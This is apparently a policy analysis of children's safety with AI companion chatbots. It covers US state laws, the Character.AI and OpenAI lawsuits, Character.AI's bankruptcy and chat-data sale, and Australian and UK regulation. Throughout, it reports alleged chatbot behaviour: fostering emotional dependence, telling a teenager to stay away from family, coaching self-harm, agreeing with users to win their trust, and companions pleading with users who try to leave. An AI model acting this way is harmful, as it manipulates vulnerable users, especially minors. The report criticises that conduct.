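In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes the usual case against leaving chatbot regulation to the states, warning that the nearly 100 state bills introduced could create a patchwork that complicates compliance and still fails to protect children. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 bills in 34 states and found that their definitions of a chatbot varied widely. Most bills never pass, so the burden is smaller than these counts suggest, but New York's memory rule and Colorado's crisis rule do conflict. The burden would be greatest for small developers, who can't pay lawyers to track a dozen statutes.

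Another argument for a national rule, separate from companies' costs, is that it would cover children in every state. A teenager in one of the 38 states without a companion law gets only the protections that general law requires and those that providers choose to offer. A federal law would also still apply when a child travelled or used a VPN to appear in another state.

One argument for state laws is that Congress hasn't passed any of its own. MultiState also argues that the states are converging on their own, with similar rules on disclosure, crises and minors. Where the rules differ, other legislatures could learn from the results, for example if Connecticut's ban pushes teenagers onto worse apps and Washington's rules don't. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that California and New York could become models for other states when legislatures reconvene in 2027.

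We learn little from state experiments unless someone measures the results. Colorado will require annual reports from providers, but NetChoice reasonably argues that raw counts of crisis referrals could reward companies for referring people too readily. Comparing states would be even harder if every provider adopted Washington's rules nationwide, because there would be no state left to compare Washington with.

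Congress could set a minimum and let states go further. That would protect teenagers in Ohio without weakening New York's protections, but companies would still face different rules in different states. The industry's main argument for a national law is uniformity, which would also require a maximum. If Congress set that maximum at disclosure and a crisis protocol, children in most of the twelve states would lose protections their legislatures have already passed.

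## Character.AI and OpenAI under lawsuits and regulators

Most state laws on AI companions aren't in force yet, but older laws have already led to changes in two of the most popular American chatbots. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though no state's companion law required it to. OpenAI began introducing extra protections for teenagers on ChatGPT that autumn. Each company acted after parents sued it over their child's death.

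### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI persona. On 22 October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Google had hired the founders that August and licensed the company's technology.

Garcia relied on laws that predate chatbots. One of her main claims was strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. She also alleged negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

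Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that a chatbot's output is speech, which its users have a First Amendment right to receive, and that the app isn't a product. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book usually can't sue the publisher for selling a defective product.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. She agreed that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, but the company hadn't persuaded her, at that early stage, that a language model's output is speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

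That line may be hard to apply. When a character tells a 14-year-old that it loves him, a lawyer could call the message either an idea or the result of a design choice. The ruling also took Garcia's allegations as true, as courts do at this stage, and it doesn't bind other judges. But after it, Character.AI and Google could no longer count on a free speech defense to end such cases early, and would have to hand over internal documents and prepare for a jury.

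### The settlement and Kentucky's suit

Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar cases. Court filings on 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with them and with Garcia on undisclosed terms. As a result, no court decided whether the app had caused any of the deaths, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling.

The day after the settlement with families, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint alleges that the app encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and exposes minors to sexual conduct, violence and drug use. The complaint also quotes the company's marketing line that "Characters are good at pretending to be real".

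Suits like Kentucky's have an advantage over the families' cases. A family has to connect the chatbot to one child's death, and the company can answer that the child was already in crisis. A state suing under consumer protection law can focus on what the company knew and what it told the public, and can ask for changes that protect everyone in the state.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

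On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited these users to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'.

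The announcement covered all minors on the platform, wherever they lived, although the age checks may not have reached every country at once. This is a clear case of spillover, because pressure mostly from American parents and officials changed what a 15-year-old in Manila could do with the app.

Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers. It had other reasons too. Garcia's case was heading for trial, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information seven weeks earlier, and Australia's online safety regulator had sent a legal notice the week before. California had just passed SB 243, but that law didn't require a ban. The lawsuits were probably the strongest reason, because each minor who used the app was a possible plaintiff.

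Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 partly because it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. Sixteen days later, Character.AI banned minors from its main feature anyway, without any such law.

To identify minors, Character.AI combined its own software, which estimates age from how people use the service, with tools from outside companies such as the identity-checking firm Persona. Adults mistaken for minors could prove their age with a face scan or an identity document. The checks annoyed some adults. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* calls the checks invasive and describes a backlash against the app's new filters, advertising and language model.

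Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos and other content with characters. The main replacement was Stories, interactive fiction in which users choose between options instead of typing whatever they like. This meant a teenager could no longer tell a character about a bad day at school.

Minors had 27 days' notice, more than twice as much as Doubao's users later got in China. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to being discontinued as a potentially harmful trait of AI companions.

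### Where the young users went

The available figures describe Character.AI's size and the growth of the market, but none of them measures displacement.

- **Monthly users.** Kentucky's complaint puts Character.AI at more than 20 million monthly active users. This total can't show how many minors left, or whether some stayed by passing as adults.
- **Minors' accounts.** About 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors in November 2026, a year after the ban. These are registered accounts, so the figure includes people who had stopped using them.
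- **Spending on rivals.** Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Most of that growth could have come before the ban, and the total doesn't separate minors from adults.

Researchers could test this better by comparing teenagers' downloads of rival apps just before and after 25 November 2025, or by asking former users what they did next. Independent testers could also pose as minors to find out how often the age checks fail. A 16-year-old who got past the checks would lose the protections for minors while still using the app, and the company would count them as an adult.

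### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its business. Chief executive Colin Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

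Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, found that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures support that. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises the amounts in Adams's court declaration, which work out as follows:

| Item | Amount per month |
| --- | --- |
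| Computing in 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing in 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | About $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Revenue in the best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Character.AI's highest monthly revenue would not have covered even its reduced computing bill of 2026. Computing and staff together cost about $4.2 million a month more than that revenue. So if August's costs were close to the average, at least about half of that month's loss was unrelated to lawyers or settlements. The rest includes legal bills, marketing and other costs, which the published figures don't separate.

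In 2025, Disney also demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters without permission, a legal issue unrelated to children's safety.

The lawsuits may have done more damage indirectly. Character.AI needed new money to cover its losses, and investors had reason to avoid a company facing an unknown number of claims. Many employees quit because they doubted it would survive. Minors held about a tenth of its American accounts, so losing their conversations probably wasn't decisive. The company also had to pay for age checks, which put off some adults. The lawsuits probably hastened a failure that was likely anyway.

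The bankruptcy shows a limit to regulating AI companions through liability. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, and a state that wins a penalty has to compete with other creditors for the company's remaining assets. A large judgment is therefore less of a deterrent to a company close to insolvency than to OpenAI or Google.

### The sale of users' chats

The company's most valuable assets included its users' conversations. On 14 October, two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general warned the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

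The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, then asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise on whether the company could sell the data. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, as anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reported.

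In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been set up in Delaware the day before. The company tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The opening bidder in Character.AI's auction offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities. The offer covered private chats, internet addresses, location-related data and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. In some of the chats, children had described self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts to characters posing as therapists or doctors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the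 agreement didn't restrict how the buyer could use the information or pass it on.

In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling sensitive chats, or any chats that users had written as minors. They also said the platform couldn't be sold without the safeguards in consumer protection and companion laws. This condition matters because a new owner might otherwise drop voluntary measures such as the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

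Smirks and Pangs won the 1 December auction. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

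Under the announced terms, adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the buyer so that the service can continue, but no accounts of under-18s or their associated data will. The states' objection probably helped to secure this exclusion, which still leaves three gaps:

- A 19-year-old's account may contain chats from when she was 16. The states wanted to protect those chats, but the exclusion covers only "accounts of under-18 users".
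- The exclusion may not protect minors who registered as adults and whom the age checks missed.
- The buyer also gets the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have built its main assets from data it had no legal right to collect. If it trained its models on minors' chats, leaving the accounts behind won't undo that.

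The announcement also doesn't specify whether anyone will delete the minors' data. The sale isn't final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

### The Raine case and ChatGPT's teen protections

California named its 2026 chatbot law after Adam Raine, a Californian who started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. He came to confide in it about his distress and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court on 26 August 2025. Like Garcia, they based their claims on product liability and negligence.

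Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike empathy and constant agreement made Adam dependent on it, and that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. If so, OpenAI had the information it needed to intervene.

OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The last point may help OpenAI in court, but it also suggests that repeated referrals, which the first California and New York laws require, aren't enough for some users.

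OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the lawsuit and launched them on 29 September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour.

Users the system classifies as under 18 may get a version designed to reduce their exposure to romantic or sexual roleplay, graphic content and depictions of self-harm. Just Security reports that trained reviewers can help decide whether to notify parents and, in rare cases, the police. OpenAI added a broader package, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026.

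OpenAI restricted ChatGPT for minors, whereas Character.AI removed their access to its main feature. This is largely because their products differ. According to OpenAI, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or practical tasks, so a ban would have deprived them of a useful tool. It also says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. These figures don't show that teenagers rarely confide in it, because a pupil can use it for both homework and comfort, and the average doesn't show the few who talk to it for hours.

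### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General became the first to sue OpenAI on behalf of a state. The suit also names Altman as a defendant. It cites Adam's death as an example of the danger to minors and alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Among other things, Florida wants to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

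On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. None had a companion law in force, so they all sued under general consumer protection laws.

States suing OpenAI argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust while misleading the public about the chatbot's safety. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends, according to WGAU's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

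The states chose separate suits partly so that each could use its own law and courts. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury, as Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. OpenAI therefore has to defend similar claims in eight places, where courts could order different changes to the same chatbot.

Between them, the states are seeking:

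- fines of up to $50,000 per violation and the deletion of user data, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026)
- further changes to how ChatGPT works
- a ban on developing AI models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values

The last demand has little to do with companionship, and a state court may hesitate to supervise AI research under a consumer law.

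OpenAI replied that it has protections for different age groups that many other products lack, and that states should make policy for the whole industry rather than for one company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will argue in court that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, and that the people who were harmed were in crisis before they used it.

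The consumer protection approach avoids part of the free speech problem. If the states show that OpenAI made false claims about safety, a court can penalise those claims without deciding whether a chatbot's replies are speech. New Mexico used a similar argument against Meta and won $375 million in penalties, and a judge added $567 million in other relief. But a company can sometimes answer a deception claim by advertising more honestly instead of making its product safer. To change ChatGPT's replies, the states will probably still have to address the speech question.

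OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits and an investigation by 42 states. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued the company in September over a school shooting, so foreign courts may add to the pressure.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began looking at AI companions before most states did. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

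The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to minors, enforce age limits and inform parents. It also asked how they make money from engagement and approve their characters. Those answers could show whether a company knew that a manipulative design kept people chatting.

By summer 2026, nearly a year later, the inquiry hadn't produced a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action, according to Just Security. It may still have led companies to improve their safeguards, since they had to describe them to a regulator. But OpenAI had promised parental controls before the orders went out, and Character.AI was already defending several lawsuits, so it is hard to credit the FTC with either company's changes.

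The FTC's choice of companies also limits what it can learn. It sent no orders to the developers of PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two worst performers in De Freitas's audit of how apps respond to farewells. A teenager who left Character.AI for either app would be using a service outside the inquiry.

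## Australia and the United Kingdom regulate foreign services

Foreign companies run most of the AI companions that people in Australia and the United Kingdom use. American lawsuits led Character.AI to restrict minors everywhere, but people in both countries mostly depend on their own regulators. Australia now requires age checks or content filters for chatbots that could show minors sexual or self-harm material. The UK's Online Safety Act covers some companions but leaves out many that only hold private conversations.

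### Australia's industry codes

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), enforces codes meant to keep minors away from age-restricted material. Industry groups drafted the codes and eSafety approved them. Most took effect on 9 March 2026. AI companions fall under the code for "designated internet services", a broad category that also includes pornography sites and file storage services such as Dropbox.

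The code applies to a chatbot because of the material it can produce, whether or not it simulates a relationship. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, explain how it works. A provider must assess in writing how likely its chatbot is to generate restricted material, which includes explicit sexual content, self-harm material and instructions for violence. Its duties then depend on the risk:

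- **High risk:** the provider must use age assurance to control access, and monitor how well this works.
- **Medium risk:** the provider can choose between age assurance and safeguards that make harmful output less likely, which it must test and update.

Companion providers must also offer crisis and mental health information, handle complaints, employ trust and safety staff, and report to eSafety every year. If a provider disobeys a direction to comply, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

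The code also covers general-purpose chatbots, so a teenager who switches from a companion app to ChatGPT still has some protection. This matters because far more Australian children have used AI assistants than companions. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports a 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, in which 79% had used an AI assistant or companion but only 8% had used a companion. Of the children who had used either, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes". That category is broad and includes asking for advice about physical health, but 22% had chatted about their feelings or the challenges in their lives.

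Other codes cover app stores and search engines, which help people find AI companions. App stores had until 9 September 2026 to assess their risks and work out their duties, which include age assurance for apps rated 18 and over. Apple had announced such checks for Australia in February. Search engines have had their own code since December 2025. It requires them to check the ages of people who log in and to blur pornographic images by default.

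The code for designated internet services also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These platforms must take complaints from users, report to eSafety and require their customers to follow Australian law. The code is one of the few rules that affect people who run a companion on their own computers, but its duties are light and don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

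### What four providers told eSafety

On 16 October 2025, before these codes took effect, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked how they had protected children between July and September that year, and all four answered.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Australians aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
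| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed users to help when they mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI models whose output it checked for harmful material | All | All except one that a partner ran | None | Some |

None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, users' own statements about their age, or both. Chai took no action even when it found a user below its minimum age.

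Chai's "No" on self-harm is open to dispute, because the company also told eSafety that it passed messages about self-harm to a separate model, which gave users "resources and de-escalation". Nomi said that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy. Even if so, this is a poor substitute for a crisis protocol, because nobody outside the company can tell when the model will respond this way.

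All the providers except Chub AI used customers' conversations to further train their models, so an intimate conversation can help a company make its next companion more engaging. Character.AI and Chai said they filtered harmful material out of this data, and Nomi said it used software to detect child abuse and self-harm material during part of the training.

eSafety didn't test any of these answers. In November 2026 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that companies' assurances can't establish whether safeguards work, and called for regulators to have stronger powers to examine systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. Some checks wouldn't need new powers. An official could open an account, type a message about self-harm and see what came back.

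### Who complied and who left

The four companies responded in different ways:

- **1 October 2025:** Chub AI geo-blocked Australia.
- **Early 2026:** Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users and removed chat for under-18s there.
- **By 8 March 2026:** Chai had ended free access in Australia, so users there need a paid subscription to chat.
- **March 2026:** Nomi had committed to "further age assurance" but had not reported introducing it.

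It isn't public whether Nomi has kept its promise. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of any companion provider being penalized under the codes.

eSafety presented the changes as following its notices and called them positive developments. The dates make the notices' influence less certain. Chub AI left two weeks before it received one, although earlier contact with eSafety or the approaching codes may have played a part. Chai's change was in place the day before most of the codes took effect, which suggests that it was preparing for them. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors worldwide, mainly under American pressure. Australian teenagers were probably affected by spillover from the United States as much as by their own regulator.

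Chub AI's departure from Australia was also incomplete. In July 2025 it began blocking sexually explicit characters there, but people who searched for some of them saw the message "Please use a VPN". The company later blocked everyone who appeared to be in Australia, but its customers already knew they could use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere.

The survey figures suggest that about 10,000 Australian children had used Chub AI, though this estimate is rough because it rests on about eight children in the sample. Any who stopped are no longer exposed to a service with no safety staff and no checks on its output. Adults also lost access, but eSafety didn't mention them in its statement.

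Chai's subscription requirement will probably keep out many children, who often have no bank card. But it doesn't verify anyone's age, and a 15-year-old whose parents pay for the app can still use it. The remaining users are those who value their companion enough to pay for it, and they may include some of the most attached.

### Which companions the UK's law covers

The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, mainly to regulate social media, search engines and pornography sites. The Act covers only chatbots that work like one of these services.

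| Type of chatbot | Position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| A companion app where people publish characters or chats for other users | Covered, because users can see each other's content |
| A chatbot that produces pornographic images or video | Covered, and must use "highly effective" age assurance |
| An assistant that searches the web | Probably covered as a search service |
| A companion that only talks privately with each user and produces no pornographic images or video | Not covered |

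As with the EU's DSA, the UK's Online Safety Act probably covers Character.AI but might not cover Replika, even if Replika encouraged a teenager to cut off her friends. The Act's pornography rules also exempt text-only content, so written erotic roleplay doesn't bring a private companion under them. Australia's definition of pornography includes high-impact sexual text.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can't close this gap itself. After opening an investigation into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, Ofcom said that it can act only on harms the Act covers, and that changing its powers is up to the government and Parliament. The minister responsible had said the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

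By early December 2026, no change to the law that year had closed the gap. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on making more chatbots protect people from illegal content (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Such a requirement would help if a companion encouraged suicide, which is a crime in the UK. But it wouldn't stop a companion from telling a 13-year-old that it will be lonely without her, because that isn't illegal.

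Many British children could be affected. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that a larger share of children than adults use chatbots, at eight in 10 compared with about two-thirds, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. On the same day in November, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on companions. The paper creates no duties, but it suggests that Ofcom's interest in companions goes beyond pornography.

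### Ofcom's investigation of Novi

Ofcom opened its first investigation of a companion provider, Novi Ltd, on 15 January 2026. Novi runs Joi.com, where people chat with AI characters. According to *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), Ofcom is concerned that Novi may have let children reach pornography without highly effective age assurance. It also suspects that Novi didn't carry out and record an assessment of whether children were likely to use the site.

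In this case, Ofcom relied only on duties about children's access, which apply to services where users can see each other's content. The case therefore won't test whether the Act can deal with emotional dependence. If Novi added a good age check and completed its assessment, its characters could keep pleading with adults to stay.

The investigation was still open in June 2026, and no outcome seems to be public as of early December. Ofcom also doesn't seem to have opened a later case against a companion provider. The closest it came was asking xAI about the risks of xAI's separate Grok service and considering whether to investigate its age checks for pornography.

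Novi has little reason to stay in the UK if compliance becomes expensive. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) puts Novi's audience in late 2025 at nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK, or about 2% to 5% of the total. Unless British users pay much more than others, Novi could leave and keep nearly all of its revenue.

### When a small provider ignores a fine

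Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It may struggle to collect the fine from a company with no assets in the UK, as Italy may with Replika's developer. Ofcom can then ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with the service, internet providers to block it, and app stores to restrict access.

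However, Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* warns that getting such an order may take a long time, during which children can still use the service.

Ofcom has more experience with pornography sites, whose providers have responded in different ways. In July, Ofcom (2026) fined the company behind fapello.com £630,000 and reported that it had blocked UK users. Another company had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom fined it £730,000 in September. In each case, £30,000 of the fine was for failing to answer a request for information properly or on time, so a provider can be fined just for ignoring such a request.

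Antoniou (2026) reported in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* that one of the sites run by a third company, 8579 LLC, was still breaking the rules when Ofcom issued its final decision. Two of the company's other sites had apparently passed to a different company during the investigation, and Ofcom made no final findings about them. A companion provider could likewise transfer its characters, software and web address to a new company without its users noticing.

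Australia has fewer ways than the UK to cut off a provider's income. Its Online Safety Act doesn't appear to let eSafety act against payment companies, as Ofcom can through the courts. The Act does let eSafety order search engines to remove links and app stores to remove apps, but only for the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse, and only after a service has ignored a removal notice. The Federal Court can order a provider to stop serving Australia if the provider repeatedly breaks the law and puts the community at significant risk.

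The app store code partly makes up for this. Apple and Google do a lot of business in Australia, so eSafety can press them to check the ages of people who download an adult companion app, even if its developer never responds to eSafety. These checks don't cover apps without an adult rating or people who use the companion through its website.

Large fines may not matter much to small companies such as Nomi, which told eSafety that it had seven staff in total. Nomi almost certainly couldn't pay a fine of A$49.5 million, and it might never have to if it left Australia.

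### Do access controls leave the relationship unregulated?

Fraser and colleagues call age checks and content filters "locks and blocks", and argue that they are necessary but not sufficient. A filter checks messages one at a time, so it can miss emotional dependence that builds up gradually. An age check lets in everyone over 18, but adults can also be vulnerable, for example when they are ill or isolated. The researchers consider Australia's code strong on access, filtering and reporting, but find few measures in it that address the user's relationship with the companion.

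Under Australia's medium-risk rule, a provider that filters out sexual and self-harm material well enough doesn't have to check ages. It could then offer a 14-year-old in Perth a companion that begs her to stay every night, and the code would do little to prevent it. Few of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded from Character.AI and Chai would count as restricted material.

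The case for age checks is still good. In eSafety's survey, 2% of children had used a companion app meant for adults, and 4% of the teenagers who had used AI said a chatbot had talked to them about kissing or sex. Those percentages are small, but 2% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 is about 50,000 people. An age check is also much easier to test than emotional dependence.

Age checks also make it easier to regulate relationships, because they tell a provider which users any rules for minors apply to. And an age check can prevent a relationship altogether if the provider then excludes minors from chat, as Character.AI did. That is a crude solution, but a 14-year-old can't become dependent on a companion she can't talk to. (Whether she finds another is a separate question, which also arises with VPN use after the UK's age checks and with Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s.)

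The criticism is therefore strongest for adults, and for minors who use filtered services without age checks. Fraser and colleagues also reasonably want providers to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice, because losing a companion suddenly can cause distress. Neither Australia's code nor eSafety's statement welcoming Chub AI's departure seems to address this risk.

The researchers' preferred model for regulating relationships is less convincing. They praise OpenAI for moving distressed users to less emotive models and alerting parents in emergencies, but they rely on the company's own descriptions and acknowledge that outsiders can't check how consistently it does this. The paper is a legal and conceptual analysis, so it doesn't measure whether any approach reduces harm. One of the three researchers discloses an honorary advisory role with eSafety, which is relevant because the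 paper calls Australia's code a promising template for other countries.

### Australia's new duty of care

Fraser and colleagues want companion providers to have a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. Australia has gone some way towards this. On 25 November 2026 its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media and games. Companies that don't take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm could be fined up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue, and people harmed by a breach will be able to take legal action against them, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026).

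An amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, is the part of the bill most relevant to companions. The lower house accepted it on 28 October with government backing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). It adds to the harms in the bill chatbot material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence in place of human relationships. The amendment probably survived the upper house, since the government supported it and the bill passed.

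If so, the nightly pleas to the 14-year-old in Perth could become a breach. But eSafety would have to show that the companion encouraged dependence as well as intimacy, and that this came at the expense of her relationships with people. A companion that is only affectionate might comply. The amendment doesn't ban children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment doesn't protect adults, who would have to rely on the general duty.

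That duty may also turn out to be narrower than the one Fraser and colleagues want. They point out that the UK set out to create a broad duty of care but ended up with fairly specific rules, which protect companies that follow them. The same could happen in Australia. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that providers will have to write a risk assessment every year. Unless eSafety looks at how a company's companions behave, the company could complete its assessment diligently and still profit from lonely customers.

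## Do users move elsewhere when access is restricted?

Researchers would have to follow the same people across all the apps they use, from before a restriction until months afterwards, to learn how many stay on the restricted companion, quit or go elsewhere. Such data are hard to find for companions. The evidence on other services is better, and results range from Australian teenagers who mostly ignored a social media ban to Chinese teenagers who seem to have mostly obeyed a limit on gaming.

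### What companion users did

The most direct evidence comes from China, where Doubao and Qwen closed their personas in July 2026. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote about the new rules and the closures, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Some users kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. Others moved it to another app, rebuilt it with their own tools, or said goodbye and stopped. Users could combine these responses, such as by testing a copy elsewhere while waiting for the original.

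Moving a companion took work, and the results varied. Users reformatted old chats, rewrote the persona's instructions and tested whether the new version remembered their shared past. One user could still talk naturally with the companion, which remembered the old details. Another's companion brought up events that had never happened. A third said the change in the companion's manner felt like losing a lover for a second time.

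Running a model at home takes equipment and skill. When someone on RedNote recommended it, another user replied that they didn't have a computer. Some people built their own interface to a company's model instead, though one commenter warned that the company could still cut them off.

Users also faced social pressure not to move. Some called people "traitors" for switching to Maoxiang, which belongs to the same company as Doubao. Others suspected that the company had closed its free personas to push people towards a paid product.

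These accounts show what people tried but not how many tried it, because Yuan and colleagues chose posts for variety. They selected 34 posts written after the shutdown, but 14 disappeared before they could collect the discussions. People would have settled into a new app or lost interest during that period.

Developers who recruited minors leaving Character.AI provide some evidence about where they went. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Dennis Colley, who launched the companion site HereHaven in January, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong said the first users of his site, OpenCharacter, came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". He gained 10,000 of these users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok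 influencers, and the site later reached 100,000 users.

Those numbers come from the developers, and it isn't clear how many of the users arrived after the ban. They are also fairly small. If all 100,000 users had been minors from Character.AI, they would equal about 5% of the 2.1 million accounts that American minors still had there a year after the ban. But OpenCharacter is one of dozens of such sites, and some users went to larger apps with few restrictions.

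### Italy's weeks without ChatGPT

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for most of April 2023, after the data protection authority restricted it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the restriction, then recovered.

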